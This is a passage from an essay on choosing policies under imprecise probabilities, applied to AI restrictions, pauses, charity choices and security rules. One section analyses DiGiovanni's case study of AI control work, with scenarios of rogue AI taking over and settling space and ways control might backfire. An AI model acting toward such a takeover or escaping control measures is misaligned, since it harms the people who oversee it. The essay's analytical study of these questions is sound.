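Better information about the risk can't restore the case for Light. Suppose she learns that p is exactly 10%. None's expected loss is then 100, and Light's is between 80.1 and 105.1. If p is exactly 90%, None's is 900 and Light's is between 720.1 and 945.1. Learning more about p would settle the choice only if it showed that p was below 0.05%, in which case None would be better. Light kept its advantage across a 900-fold range for the risk, but loses it when its effect might be slightly harmful.

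E-admissibility also permits None, which is the best of the five policies if Light raises the risk by 5% and p is below about 8.3%. In a choice between only Light and None, Gamma-maximin picks None, whose highest expected loss is 900 against Light's 945.1. Minimax regret picks Light, because Light is at most 45.1 worse than None, while None can be 179.9 worse than Light. Gamma-maximin picked Strict from the whole table when the effects were known, but it would pick None if every policy might fail to reduce the risk, since each of the others would add its cost to an expected loss of 900.

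A policy that could backfire does not necessarily cause this trouble, because r is the policy's expected effect under a given member of the set. Suppose Light will either cut the risk by 20% or raise it by 5%. A member that gives the rise a 30% chance still yields an expected cut of 12.5%, and the chance of a rise must exceed 80% before Light raises the risk in expectation. If every member puts that chance below 40%, the expected cut is more than 10% under all of them, and Light beats None throughout the range from 0.1% to 90%. Showing that None is permissible therefore requires not only a list of ways a policy might go wrong but also an argument that a reasonable person could give those outcomes enough weight.

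### Whether restrictions on AI would backfire

Some well-informed people expect restrictions on AI to do more harm than good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments not to restrict AI development because such policies are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with earlier technologies such as electricity. They write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

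They mainly criticise nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. With few models available, many applications would depend on the same one, and attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Governments that relied on restrictions would also neglect other defences and be badly exposed if somebody leaked a model. In slides for a talk, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes such shocks "much more sudden".

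*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restrictions can't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Restrictions would therefore provide a delay of a few months at most, and the damage would be greater when they eventually failed.

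That argument depends on whether hospitals and power companies use the extra months to fix their systems, which lowers the risk, or relax, which may raise it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. They are more pessimistic about stronger restrictions, partly because the American government has done little so far to strengthen society's defences. But that inaction is also a reason to doubt their own proposal, which they acknowledge needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

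The reader who objected that worthless forecasts can't show that the risk is small makes the same point about restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. They can still appeal to their view that governments owe people a justification for limiting their freedom. That political value is a reason to prefer None when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't support the claim that r is negative.

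They would rather have policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Let b be the benefit that a policy brings whatever happens with AI. It beats None when

b + 1,000rp > c.

If b is greater than the cost and r is never negative, this is true at every value of p, including zero. The policymaker then doesn't need a range for the risk.

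However, a policy that helps when the risk is negligible may do harm when the risk is high. Suppose a policy brings a benefit of 5 after costs but raises the risk by 5%. Its net value is 5 − 50p, so it is worth having only if p is below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor say some of their own recommendations are of this kind. They want governments to promote competition, including through the release of downloadable models, but concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. A policymaker whose range for p reaches 90% has more reason to hesitate.

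### Would a pause help?

The debate about an AI pause involves the same disagreement. Supporters argue that AI companies feel they must hurry because their rivals are hurrying. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* makes this argument and cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would favour a pause if everyone else joined. On this view, a binding agreement would remove the reason to hurry.

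Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that delay would give society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". In July 2026, he and five co-authors published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force laboratories to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries. If that worked, it would reduce the concentration that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

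Opponents of a pause doubt that researchers would use the time well. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push research on aligning AI back towards pure theory. As an example of such theory, she cites the "assistance game" programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016, which she says most people now consider irrelevant to modern deep learning. She thinks early theoretical work may also have done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave. The push towards theory would probably be weaker today than in 2023, because a pause on new models would leave researchers with far more capable systems to experiment on.

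Critics also worry that a temporary pause would become a permanent ban, and that humanity would lose the benefits of superintelligence. That loss would be large, but it would not raise the risk of catastrophe. It belongs in c in the formula, so a high enough p can outweigh it, whereas a high p makes Belrose's mechanism worse because that mechanism belongs in r.

People's views about r may be connected to their views about p. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's basic assumptions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning its goals. Someone who shares those assumptions will tend to think that the risk is low and that extra time would achieve little, so the side effects of a restriction will dominate. Someone who rejects them will tend to think both the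 risk and the value of extra time are high.

Suppose the policymaker's credal set pairs a 5% increase in risk from Light with a p of 0.1%, and a 20% cut with a p of 90%. Light is then 0.15 worse than None in the first case and 179.9 better in the second. Maximality still permits None, but minimax regret favours Light by a factor of about 1,200, compared with a factor of four when the set included every combination of p and r.

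### Mogensen's argument from distant consequences

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses maximality to raise a broader doubt about whether someone who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, has any reason to prefer one good cause to another. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to sick children. An average wish costs about $7,500, and the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life with bednets at about $4,500. These figures, which make bednets seem far better, cover only the direct effects.

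Mogensen argues that the indirect effects are much larger and that nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. Studies disagree even about whether saving children's lives increases the population, since parents may respond by having fewer children. A change in population would slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, raising the chance of extinction by one in ten quadrillion would cancel the benefit of saving one child.

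No evidence rules out a change that small in either direction. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable credal set will include some probability function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, maximality permits donating to either charity. He admits that he can't prove his claim about credal sets and is relying on intuition. He also doesn't insist that maximality is correct, but he knows of no rule that is better overall. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but doesn't know how to defend them.

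E-admissibility gives the same verdict when these are the only two charities. If there were more, it might exclude Make-A-Wish. A function on which bednets do harm by increasing the population would presumably rank family planning above both, and a function on which bednets have some other harmful side effect would favour a charity that addresses it. Make-A-Wish would then be like Medium in the policy example, because it would beat each rival under some function but would not be the best under any. Mogensen isn't sure that good enough alternatives exist. An intervention that seems sensible may have no effect or make things worse.

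He briefly applies the argument to efforts to prevent extinction, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI. These efforts at least aim at the outcome that dominates the calculation, but he sees no good evidence that they succeed, and their results may take far too long to observe. He expects that maximality will not require anyone to prefer them.

### DiGiovanni's case study

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) develops this suspicion into an argument about AI safety. He holds that a person has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another only if she has grounds to expect its total consequences to be better. He argues that our understanding of total consequences is too coarse to provide such grounds, so impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. Possibilities nobody has thought of widen the ranges of expected value further.

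His case study is work on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He divides the long-run future into four outcomes. For each, he gives rough ranges for how the work changes its probability and for how good it would be, and he regards these ranges as guesses.

| Long-run outcome | Change in its probability | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI takes over and settles space | −2 to +1 percentage points | 0 to 1 |
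| Benevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect is the sum of each change multiplied by the corresponding value. In one combination, control work makes a rogue takeover two points less likely, and the other three outcomes become more likely by 1, 0.1 and 0.9 points. With values of 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the net effect is

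−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total falls to −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs, each with one positive and one negative total.

| Change in the chance of rogue AI | What differs within the pair | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | A benevolent human future is worth 2 | +0.0058 |
| −2 points | A benevolent human future is worth 0.2 | −0.0122 |
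| −0.5 points | Control work makes a takeover less likely | +0.0005 |
| +0.5 points | Control work makes a takeover more likely | −0.0045 |
| −0.2 points | Benevolent humans gain all of that probability | +0.0010 |
| −0.2 points | "Anything else" gains four-fifths of it | −0.0003 |

Two of the three negative totals come from cases where the work succeeds in making a takeover less likely. They are negative because of what might happen in place of a takeover, and because a future run by AI might be fairly good by impartial standards. The policymaker in the running example has already settled how bad a catastrophe would be by assigning it a loss of 1,000. If she counts only a rogue takeover as a catastrophe, the work reduces her loss by 20, 20, 5, −5, 2 and 2 in the six cases. It does harm in only one of them, but under maximality one harmful case is enough to keep the work from being required.

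For her, then, the argument depends on the first range in the table, and on whether a reasonable person could expect control work to make a takeover more likely. DiGiovanni suggests it could do so by speeding up the development of more capable AI, making companies complacent about badly aligned systems, or attracting people who would otherwise have done more useful safety work. These claims are mostly about the next few years, so researchers could look for evidence, for instance by checking whether companies that adopt control methods spend less on alignment.

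The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the long-run future, think the ranges should be much narrower. They don't believe that any reasonable credal set includes a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. Neither side has measurements to show how much weight the harmful mechanisms deserve. DiGiovanni thinks any exact weighting would be arbitrary, but his conclusion also requires that some reasonable weightings make the harms outweigh the benefits.

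### Objections from the 2026 essay competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published a set of critiques of DiGiovanni's argument from an essay competition. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker. They withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds significantly. This is perhaps unsurprising, since DiGiovanni had written the argument being criticized and Mogensen had published a related one.

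One entry in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) considers someone whose credence that an AI pause would lower existential risk runs from 45% to 65%. She can support a pause, oppose it or ignore the issue. If pushing in the right direction is worth 1 and pushing in the wrong direction is worth −1, supporting a pause has an expected value between −0.1 and 0.3, opposing it has between −0.3 and 0.1, and ignoring it has 0. Supporting a pause is best at credences above 50%, and opposing it is best below 50%. Ignoring the issue is better than supporting a pause below 50% and better than opposing it above 50%. Maximality therefore permits all three options, because none of them is better than another at every credence in her range.

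The entry's objection is that a person with a credence of exactly 50% would have the same three options. Maximality discards the information that the range leans towards a pause being helpful, whereas minimax regret uses it. The largest regret is 0.2 for supporting a pause, 0.3 for ignoring it and 0.6 for opposing it, so minimax regret recommends support.

The example also leaves out how much a pause would help or hurt. If a pause would either cut the risk by 20% or raise it by 5%, someone 45% confident that it would help expects a cut of 6.25%, and someone 65% confident expects a cut of 11.25%. Setting aside the pause's other drawbacks, every credence in the set would then support it, including those below 50%, on which it would probably backfire.

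In the winning essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences but tries to get more guidance from them. On standard assumptions, an option that isn't best under any function is worse than some lottery over the others, as Medium is worse than a coin toss between Light and Strict. Thornley argues that a person can sometimes identify and exclude such options, then choose one that is uniquely best under some function. Clifton found the argument neat but thought that being best under one function was too little support for a choice. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another, under which it is better to leave and campaign for a pause. In the policy example, Thornley's method would exclude Medium and Clumsy, but it would not exclude None if Light might raise the risk.

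### Degrees of justification and the midpoint rule

Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality, a choice can be optional because it is worse on a single function, even if it is much better on all the others. Suppose a group of people will suffer lifelong torture unless someone acts, and the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. Yet a tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would make acting mandatory, even though the case for acting was almost as strong before.

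Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. When the lowest expected gain from acting is negative and the highest is positive, the degree is

(lowest + highest) / (highest − lowest).

The result lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the midpoint of the range. When Light's effect was uncertain, its expected saving compared with None ran from −45.1 to 179.9. This gives a degree of 134.8/225, or about 0.6, which is a fairly strong reason to adopt Light. To compare two options with ranges, Vinding subtracts one midpoint from the other and divides by half the sum of the ranges' widths. An option that does better under every function counts as fully better. He offers these formulas as simple illustrations and expects better ones exist.

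Clifton pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse this comparison. Vinding himself gave an example in which four functions assign expected values to options A and B and to a background prospect Z that occurs whichever option a person chooses.

| | A | B | Z | A with Z | B with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Function 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
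| Function 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Function 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Midpoint of range | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Without Z, A has the higher midpoint and is better to a degree of 0.5, but adding Z gives B the higher midpoint and makes it better to the same degree. A's advantage over B under the four functions is 1, −1, −1 and 1 with or without Z. Z changes only which functions produce the ends of each range. Vinding replies that a person may reasonably compare her expectations about total outcomes, which Z does affect. He adds that a reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking.

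The running example shows why this is awkward in practice. Measured by savings relative to None, Light is better to a degree of 0.6. Measured by total expected losses, None runs from 1 to 900 (midpoint 450.5) and Light from 0.9 to 945.1 (midpoint 473), so None is better, though only to a degree of about 0.02. The two calculations differ only in whether they include the loss that the policymaker would face anyway, so a policymaker who used the rule could reverse her advice by including or excluding that loss.

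Clifton suggests comparing two options by the midpoint of the differences between them, which the background can't affect. This gives Light an advantage of 67.4 over None, however she presents the figures. But he notes that this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose three functions value A at 1, 1 and −2, B at −1, 2 and −1, and C at 0 throughout. The differences between A and B are 2, −1 and −1. The midpoint is 0.5, halfway between 2 and −1, so A beats B. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A.

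The other judges had different doubts. Mogensen thought that maximality is about whether a person should prefer one option, which is a yes-or-no question, and wasn't sure what a graded answer would mean. Clifton and DiGiovanni both worried that the ends of the ranges are too vague to support even a degree. For example, if the worst effect in the set for Light were a 20% rise in the risk instead of a 5% rise, Light's degree of 0.6 would fall to almost zero. Vinding accepts that degrees can be vague, but thinks they will leave fewer choices undecided than maximality does. That seems right where one side of a range is much longer than the other, as in the torture case, but doubtful for a pause, where people disagree about both ends.

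### Counting every effect for all time

Mogensen and DiGiovanni reach their broadest conclusions by counting all the effects of an action, however distant. Few governments do that. Mogensen notes that his argument assumes we discount later events little or not at all merely for being later. At the 7% yearly rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a loss a century from now counts about 1/870 as much as the same loss today. A policymaker who discounts at that rate, or who counts only people now alive, can ignore most of the distant effects that make it hard to choose between funding bednets and granting wishes.

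DiGiovanni agrees that his conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other values with a very long reach, and leaves rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion in place. The third prize-winning essay tries to recover some guidance for altruists by starting from an act's effects on each individual. Altruists would set aside the people for whom nobody can tell whether the act is better or worse, and prefer it if it is better for someone else and worse for no one else. DiGiovanni liked the approach but doubted that it would guide many real choices, since donating to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

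In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler starts with a button that a person clearly has reason to press because it is certain to prevent a catastrophe. He then adds uncertainty and ways for the button to backfire, one step at a time, and asks when the preference for pressing it becomes arbitrary. AI policy falls somewhere in this series of cases, and a shorter time horizon makes it more like the first one.

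A government that cares only about its present citizens still has to judge whether a pause would help, because the mechanisms that Belrose, Kokotajlo, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe would all operate within years or decades. Changing the policy could make that judgment easier. Funding experiments on existing models during a pause would give alignment researchers less reason to retreat into theory, and funding protection for hospitals and power grids would make the end of the pause less dangerous. Each change should raise the lowest r that a reasonable person could expect. Once that figure is above zero, evidence about the risk becomes useful again. If Light were certain to remove at least 1% of the risk, it would beat None wherever p was above 1%, and if it were certain to remove more than 10%, it would beat None across the policymaker's whole range.

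## Experiments with people and software agents

Arguments about decision rules often appeal to what a sensible person would do in an imagined case, such as Elga's two bets or White's painted coin. Experimenters have tested what people choose when they don't know the probabilities, and measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague. They have also built software that follows rules for credal sets and counted how often it comes to harm.

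### Ellsberg's urns

Besides the three-colour urn, Ellsberg devised a simpler problem with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* describes a version in which a person chooses an urn, bets on a colour, and wins $100 if the ball drawn is that colour.

Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known mix. As with the three-colour urn, no single probability function can explain this, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below 50%. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

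In *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) relied on hypothetical choices that he put to noted economists. He remarked that real trials would probably have uncovered a series of biases, including a colour preference. He was challenging Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a rational person always acts as if she had a probability for every event. Savage offered the axioms as norms, but Ellsberg was more interested in whether they predict what people choose after reflection. The economist Howard Raiffa concluded instead that people who violate the axioms may need more practice in following them.

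Raiffa also had a practical answer to the puzzle. A person who can choose her colour freely can do so by tossing a coin, which gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains. Ellsberg accepted that this could affect people's choices, and his questions did not let them choose both a colour and an urn freely.

Gamma-maximin would produce the usual preference for the known urn, but it is far too cautious to describe most people. If the unknown urn could hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, the lowest expected value of a bet on red is zero, so anyone following the rule would prefer a known urn with a single red ball. Ellsberg described milder behaviour, writing that many people act as if the worst outcomes were "somewhat more likely" than their best estimates imply. Someone whose best guess is 50 red balls might bet as if there were 45.

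Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, measured ambiguity aversion by looking for the point at which people become indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. They found it "only as a secondary phenomenon". But experimenters often ask several questions and pay for one picked at random, which can hide some ambiguity aversion. If someone bets on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black in another, her overall chance of winning is 50% whatever the mix. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of the ambiguity-averse people in their experiment treated their choices as a single problem in this way. Some people who appear neutral may therefore be ambiguity-averse but hedging across questions.

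### Climate negotiators and conflicting experts

These experiments usually test students, but Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference, including 43 climate negotiators. For comparison, they also tested 189 university students in Italy.

Each person compared an urn containing 50 red and 50 black balls with three others. In the first of these, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. In the second, one expert said all the balls were red and another said they were all black. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent records. The third held 100 balls in an unknown mix. Participants chose which colour to bet on, so they could have used Raiffa's coin. Policymakers could win €50 for a correct bet, though only one in every 50 would play for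 real money.

| Alternative to the known urn | Policymakers who preferred the known urn | Policymakers who were indifferent | Students who preferred the known urn | Students who were indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss sets the colour | 30% | 51% | 17% | 71% |
| Two experts disagree | 51% | 29% | 62% | 31% |
| Unknown mix | 58% | 28% | 70% | 21% |

Only 18% of the policymakers and 12% of the students were indifferent in all three comparisons, as someone with a single symmetrical probability function would be. The urn with two experts most resembles the debate about AI risk, although the concerned and skeptical forecasters disagree less completely than the two experts do. About half of the policymakers preferred to avoid a bet on which the experts disagreed, while a fifth preferred to take it.

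The urn with the coin toss tests whether people are ambiguity-averse because they find the arithmetic hard. Working out its 50% chance takes two steps but involves no unknown probabilities. Berger and Bosetti found that 22 of the 46 ambiguity-averse policymakers, and 93 of the 133 ambiguity-averse students, were indifferent between that urn and the known one, so they could apparently do the sum and still disliked the unknown mix. Bosetti and two colleagues later ran an experiment at an actuarial conference in Berlin, reasoning that people who price complex risks for a living should show almost no ambiguity aversion if complexity were the cause. According to Bocconi University, the risk experts were as afraid of the unknown as everyone else.

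These results make it less likely that the preference comes from a simple mistake in calculation, but they don't show that it is rational. Berger and Bosetti describe a dispute among theorists about this. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behaviour such as avoiding information, as the policymaker would in the example of the informant and the coin. Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors reply that a person can fully understand probability and still recognise that she has less information than expected utility theory requires. They distinguish choices that a person can convince others are right from choices that others can't convince her are wrong. Counting how many people prefer the known urn doesn't settle the dispute, since a majority can share a mistake.

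It also doesn't predict which AI policy an ambiguity-averse official would support. Berger and Bosetti cite climate models in which ambiguity aversion favours stricter environmental policy. The policy table has the same pattern, because Strict's expected loss depends less on the probability of catastrophe than any other option's does. But when the policies might fail or backfire, Gamma-maximin recommended None. An official who dislikes unknown probabilities could therefore support or oppose regulation, depending on whether the risk of catastrophe or the effects of regulation seem more uncertain to her.

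### The cost of rounding a forecast

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a test of whether vague language also discards useful information.

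The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, in the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into two, three or seven bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely; three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence; and seven correspond to the verbal scales that American intelligence agencies use. The researchers then compared Brier scores before and after rounding.

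| Scale | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven unequal bins, the official 2015 scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were close to zero before rounding. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. Rounding her forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bins, raises the expected score to 0.0725, which is 270% worse. Rounding it to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises it to 0.022, which is about 13% worse.

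That lowest bin, from 0% to 14%, matters most for the policy example because it contains the thresholds for Light (0.05%), for the rule that costs 10 (5%) and for choosing Strict over Light (about 12.5%). Across all forecasters, rounding estimates in this bin made the average score 3.4% worse but the median score 0.5% better. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Superforecasters lost accuracy under both scoring rules. So the best forecasters' small probabilities were more accurate when left unrounded, while the others often did no better with their exact figures than with a flat 7%.

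The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but their data include no forecasts of events several years away. They also report that superforecasters' scores became detectably worse, on average, when their forecasts were rounded into fewer than about 11 bins. Eleven equal bins would each be about nine percentage points wide, so 0.1% and 5% would fall in the same bin.

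Their test also doesn't compare single numbers with credal sets, because they replaced every range with its midpoint. They consider this the proper way to handle uncertainty about a probability, but defenders of credal sets reject it. The experiment shows that someone with good grounds for saying 2% loses accuracy by saying "unlikely", but it gives no reason to think that someone without such grounds would gain accuracy by picking a number.

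### A worst-case agent in a world with traps

Researchers can test decision rules with software, because a program follows whatever rule it is given and can face the same danger hundreds of times. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns from rewards and, as under Gamma-maximin, takes the action with the best worst-case expected value. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research that differs from ordinary credal sets mainly in how learning works. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of the value it expected from them, which is meant to keep its later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start. In the example of the informant and the coin, an agent that reasoned this way would take the bet after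 either answer.

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one with a 70% chance of giving a reward of 1 and the other with a 30% chance. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 70% lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse of the two worlds, whereas the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability. Regret in the table is how far an agent's expected reward fell short of that of the best policy for someone who knew everything about the world.

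| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the worst-case agent did as well as a correct Bayesian agent and far better than a badly mistaken one. In safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The better lever earns 0.4 more per pull in safe worlds, so this regret is equivalent to choosing the worse lever 99 times.

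The mistaken Bayesian is an easy opponent, however. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped lever costs 9.6 in expectation. Leaving aside what the agent might learn along the way, it should avoid the better-paying lever whenever it gives a risky world a probability above

0.4/(0.4 + 9.6) = 4%.

A Bayesian who started at 10% or 50% would therefore have been cautious too. The Bayesian agent that met so many catastrophes was 99% confident of safety, even though nearly all the worlds it faced were dangerous. Its failure is a good argument against false confidence, but a weaker one for ignoring probabilities altogether.

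Aryal and colleagues concede something similar about another of their tests. One lever pays with a probability between 30% and 70%, the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second lever, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian might choose the first and average only 0.3, but one who treats all allowed probabilities as equally likely would also choose the second. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing the second lever even if the first repeatedly pays more, which protects it against an opponent setting a trap but otherwise wastes rewards.

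### Known risks and unknown ones

Worst-case rules of this kind protect an agent that doesn't know the odds, but they can still let it take a severe risk when it does know them. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* illustrates this with a simulated car that must reach a goal. The direct route passes three hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing a crash, so the car crashes on about 27% of drives. This route earns an average reward of 20.4, while a long, safe detour always earns 14. If the driver knows these figures exactly, her credal set has only one member, so Gamma-maximin reduces to maximising expected value and she takes the direct route. With these rewards, she would take the detour only if she thought the crash probability at each hazard could be as high as about 17%. Learning more about the hazards could therefore lead her to switch from the safe detour to the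 direct route, despite its 27% crash rate.

The proposed remedy is to be cautious about outcomes as well as probabilities. For each option, the agent averages the losses in the worst share of outcomes, here a tenth, using the least favourable probability distribution in its credal set. It then picks the option with the lowest average. The width of the credal set depends on the data. The crash probability could still be as high as 85% after one pass through a hazard without a crash, 21% after eight such passes, and 9% after twenty.

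Three programs drove the car. The first maximised expected reward using its best estimates, crashed on about 27% of drives, and earned 19.1 on average. The second was cautious about bad outcomes but also relied on its best estimates, so it drove straight into the hazards as long as its data contained no crash. The third combined a credal set with caution about outcomes. It took the detour and never crashed, but earned about a quarter less than the first. On a larger map, the same caution reduced the reward much less, because the direct route was worth 169.4 on average and the detour 164.

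A simulated hospital gave similar results. Programs chose whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carried a penalty of 20, far higher than the penalty for any unnecessary treatment, and the training data included only about six cases of one unusual form of sepsis. Compared with a program that used only its best estimates, the credal program reduced the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. When the training data included 30 cases of the unusual form, the best-estimate program's average penalty in the worst cases fell to 7.4, so most of the advantage of using a credal set disappeared.

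The same rule gives odd advice on the policy example. If the probability of catastrophe without a policy is known to be 5%, Light has an expected loss of 40.1 and Strict 70, so Light is better on average. But over the worst tenth of outcomes, Light's average loss is 400.1 and Strict's is 250, so the rule favours Strict. It switches to Strict once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 1.25%, compared with about 12.5% when the policies are judged by expected loss. Gamma-maximin lacks this kind of caution about a small known risk.

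But at 90%, the top of the policymaker's range, even Strict leaves a 36% chance of catastrophe. The worst tenth of outcomes then consists entirely of catastrophes, whichever policy she chooses. The average loss in that tenth is 1,000 for None, 1,000.1 for Light and 1,050 for Strict, so choosing the policy with the best worst case across her range means doing nothing. Unlike the car, which had a safe detour, and the hospital, which had intensive care, the policymaker has no option that makes a catastrophe unlikely at every probability she considers possible.

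She also can't check her choice afterwards as the researchers did. They generated 150 sets of data and drove each planned route 1,000 times, whereas she will see only one outcome. If she adopts Strict and no catastrophe follows, that result had a probability of 99.96% if her lowest estimate is right and 64% if her highest is right, so it would favour the lowest over the highest by a factor of only about 1.6.

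## How governments decide when a probability is unknown

Governments often have to choose a policy without being able to check afterwards whether it was right. A security agency can't count the attacks it prevented, and a water company can't find out how a different reservoir would have performed over the same thirty years. Officials in both fields have found ways to justify decisions without a usable probability, and the policymaker can try their methods on her range of 0.1% to 90%.

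### The attack rate at which body scanners pay

In 2008 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing airport body scanners, which can find non-metallic explosives that metal detectors miss. In 2011 a federal court ordered the agency to consult the public about the scanners. According to *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, security rules had largely escaped cost-benefit analysis, partly because the probabilities involved are so poorly understood. When TSA published its proposal, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that assesses federal rules, complained that the proposal lacked even a break-even analysis.

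TSA's final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), includes a break-even analysis, which solves for the unknown probability instead of taking it as an input. TSA imagined a bomber destroying a passenger aircraft and killing everyone aboard. It valued each life at $9.1 million, added the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response, and divided the total by the scanners' yearly cost of $204.57 million.

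| Aircraft destroyed | Assumed loss | Scanners pay for themselves if they avert |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4,811 million | one attack every 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2,791 million | one every 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1,434 million | one every 7 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1,305 million | one every 6.4 years |
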